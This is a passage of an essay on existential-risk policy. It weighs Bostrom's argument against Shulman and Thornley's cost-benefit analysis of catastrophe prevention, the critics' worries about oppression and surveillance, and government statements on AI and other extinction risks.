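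This explains well why governments spend less than a total utilitarian would like, but not why they would spend less than their own citizens' safety is worth, since a state benefits whenever the gain to its own people exceeds the cost. Countries have also sometimes overcome the temptation to wait. Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues (2017), in *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Nearly every state has ratified it, although many of the benefits will go to later generations. Farquhar and colleagues warn that many existential risks may be much harder to deal with.

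Bostrom also blames scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow very little as the number of victims rises. Farquhar and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If we react to human deaths in the same way, we will treat a disaster that kills everyone much like one that kills a few million.

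Governments cannot learn by trial and error how to prevent extinction, so they would have to foresee the danger, win support for acting while it is still hypothetical, and get the precautions right the first time. Bostrom thinks few institutions can do this consistently.

As evidence of neglect, Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in August 2012. His chart shows fewer papers on "human extinction" than on "dung beetle", "star trek" or "zinc oxalate". Its scale runs to 1,000 papers, but it gives no exact counts. A forum post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, reports a similar search of Google Scholar in February 2019 for work published since 2018. The search found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction, or 940 with "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" included.

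The comparison is rather weak evidence. A virologist who develops a vaccine may do more to prevent extinction than a philosopher who writes about it, but the search would find only the philosopher's paper. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that much research bears on particular risks. According to the forum post, governments and others outside academia probably spend far more on human extinction than on dung beetles. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the literature has also grown since 2012. To find out whether governments neglect these risks, we need to compare what protection costs with what it is worth.

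### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply cost-benefit analysis to events that would kill at least 5 billion people, without giving special weight to the distant future. American agencies already use this method to judge safety regulations.

They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent existential risk from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

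1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent

If the rate is constant, this is about 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They put a dollar value on that reduction using official figures for the value of saving a life, which agencies work out from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.

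| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | About 917,000 |
| Value of saving one life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Present value of the benefit | $646 billion | $8 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

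About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans alive today. On the cautious assumptions, their share is $517 billion, so the programme would be worth its cost even if the government ignored the benefits to future generations and foreigners.

The most doubtful number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across all the ways the world might be given our evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one case in 1,000. This is plausible, but it is a judgement, and so are the estimates by Ord that they start from. Their case can withstand considerable doubt about these figures, but not unlimited doubt. On the cautious assumptions, the programme would break even by removing about 3 per cent of the risk they assume. If the true risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove a third of that lower risk, or about 13 per cent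 with their preferred discount rate and value of a life.

Their case for pandemic prevention is stronger because they can base it on history. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic proposals to cost. If such pandemics happen about once a century, that reduction would prevent one in five of them.

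Bostrom hoped that a major disaster short of extinction might make people take existential risk more seriously. COVID-19 gives this hope little support. Shulman and Thornley report that American spending on preventing future pandemics has hardly risen since 2019, when the country spent about $3 billion on biosecurity. In 2022, Congress dropped $2.7 billion of planned funding from a large spending bill. Living Americans would have benefited from more spending too, so future generations' lack of a vote cannot explain why it hardly rose. Shulman and Thornley suggest that few people gain personally from campaigning for safety, and that politicians win little favour by preventing disasters that voters do not expect.

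In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a different method to reach a similar conclusion about AI. They consider how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid the risk that AI able to do all economically valuable work destroys humanity. They find that even a low risk justifies large investments in safety, and that the planner may prefer not to develop such AI if the risk cannot be eliminated. The planner might accept the risk if wellbeing could rise without limit as people became richer, but would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

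### What future people would add

A government that uses its normal discount rate can practically ignore the distant future. At 3 per cent a year, saving a life a thousand years from now, valued at $7 million, has a present value of about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would then hardly change the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

Without discounting, future lives would outweigh everything else. Suppose one in ten of the catastrophes in the calculation would be existential. Cutting catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points then cuts existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, which saves an expected trillion lives on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate. At $7 million each, those lives would justify spending roughly 60,000 times what the world produces in a year. Dividing that sum by 100,000 to allow for later dangers and a shrinking population still leaves $70 trillion.

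Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it might build self-sustaining underground colonies, pay scientists to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Most voters would reject such a policy, so no democracy could keep it up for long.

They argue that little would be lost by following cost-benefit analysis instead, because the measures that reduce existential risk most cheaply also save many lives soon. Further measures would achieve less. If an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of leading to existential catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Either alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the second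 measure to the first would remove only another quarter of a point.

This will not satisfy someone who fully accepts Bostrom's arithmetic. If the cheaper policy left existential risk just 0.01 percentage points higher, the difference would be worth a trillion lives on the Earth-only estimate. Shulman and Thornley reply that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. They want longtermists to commit, in politics, to measures that either pass a cost-benefit test or reflect what citizens are willing, for moral reasons, to pay. This is sensible political advice, but it limits how people should act on Bostrom's argument and doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

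Future people would still count to the extent that voters care about them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start to rebuild. In one survey, 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. These results give some support to Bostrom's belief that most people would favour reducing existential risk after reflection, although they do not show how much people would pay.

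### Could such high stakes excuse oppression?

Cost-benefit analysis limits what a government may sacrifice. On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the United States should pay at most about $1.6 trillion to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom's calculation sets no practical limit, which worries his political critics.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that if reducing existential risk by a fraction of a percentage point matters so much, it could justify almost any means, including steps that lead to millions of deaths. She accepts that many longtermists do not contemplate such measures, but says that even those who oppose them offer few safeguards. Cremer and Kemp attribute a similar concern to Torres and the philosopher Peter Singer.

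In his 2013 paper, Bostrom does not recommend harming anyone. He compares reducing existential risk with saving a billion lives, not with taking them, and he calls maxipok a rule of thumb that leaves room for other moral ends. In his FAQ he considers only methods that break no moral prohibition. But these limits do not come from the calculation, and someone who judged acts purely by their results would see no basic difference between killing people and failing to save them. It would be dangerous for a government to use the arithmetic alone, as the critics say, but Bostrom does not propose this, and the danger does not show that his estimate of the stakes is wrong.

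The charge of neglecting present suffering applies more directly to the 2013 text. Crary objects that longtermists treat climate change as less urgent because some people would probably survive it, even though it is already killing and displacing people, many of them from groups that have long suffered injustice. In a note, Bostrom suggests that as society worries more about existential risk, it might worry less about smaller dangers, including terrorist attacks and natural disasters that kill a few thousand people. Crary condemns this kind of trade-off, but Bostrom suggests it to keep the total amount of fear from growing, because people could exploit that fear.

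Any choice of priorities leaves some problems with less attention, so the fact that Bostrom's does too cannot by itself refute him. Crary's deeper objection is that we cannot understand injustice by adding up wellbeing from a detached point of view. If she is right, much of public policy, including the cost-benefit analysis that Shulman and Thornley use, has the same fault.

The paper also gives some basis for the worry about surveillance. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. If we keep drawing without better global coordination, surveillance or control of dangerous information, we may eventually draw a black ball, a technology that is easy to make, does enormous harm and allows no effective defence. He says some future dangers might require every state to monitor each significant group or individual in its territory. But he warns in a note that monitoring everyone in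 the world would itself create significant existential risks, such as permanent rule by a repressive totalitarian regime.

Bostrom developed the image of the urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless we greatly strengthen preventive policing and global governance. Cremer and Kemp describe one of his illustrations, in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials can send drones or police to stop a suspected attack. They call this his preferred solution and fear that it would encourage aspiring autocrats.

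"Preferred" is too strong, because Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and argues that a society would need surveillance if it were. But a ruler could easily ignore that condition. Bostrom also says that in some scenarios the surveillance system would have to exist before anyone invented the technology, so a government would have to build it based on a guess.

Maxipok itself can count against surveillance. If a monitoring system lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by two, it would make an OK outcome less likely. But the officials who estimated these probabilities might also control the system, which would give them reason to exaggerate the danger of extinction and play down the danger of tyranny.

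Cremer and Kemp give historical evidence for this concern. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to greatly expand official secrecy. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, after accounting for the severity and size of the disaster. Governments may take more powers because they expect things to go badly, and the study cannot easily rule this out, but the nuclear example is hard to dismiss.

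Neither example depended on counting future lives, since fear for people alive at the time was enough. A government that followed Shulman and Thornley's advice would therefore also need safeguards against abuse. Astronomical stakes add to the danger because they make it harder to say when a restriction is excessive.

Cremer and Kemp recommend that citizens' assemblies examine proposals to reduce existential risk and that a wider public approve them. They think ordinary citizens would be extremely unlikely to sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in humanity's distant prospects. They are surely right about this, and public approval would be a useful check on emergency powers. It would do less to correct the neglect of future generations, because the voters would have to bear the burden themselves.

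### What governments have endorsed

Official interest in existential risk grew slowly. A news article from April 2013, *How are humans going to become extinct?*, presented Bostrom's paper as a call for international policymakers to pay attention. Finland's foreign ministry later funded a 2017 report by Farquhar and colleagues. They repeat Parfit and Bostrom's case but warn against overconfidence in it, and they also appeal to the principle, which many governments already accept, that future generations deserve as much protection as we do. Existential risks appeared in *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks.

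In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The wording resembles Bostrom's title, but the claim is weaker. It places extinction from AI beside other large risks, whereas Bostrom thinks existential risk should dominate the decisions of impartial altruists. The statement gives no reasons, so someone could sign it only out of concern for people alive today.

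By late 2026, governments were discussing AI risk at the highest level but had agreed on few firm limits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for international oversight of AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that the most advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. But the declaration was not binding and set no common limits on risk.

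A government can support all of these measures to protect its own citizens. It would need Bostrom's argument only to justify spending more than their safety is worth, and by Shulman and Thornley's figures the United States is still far from spending that much.
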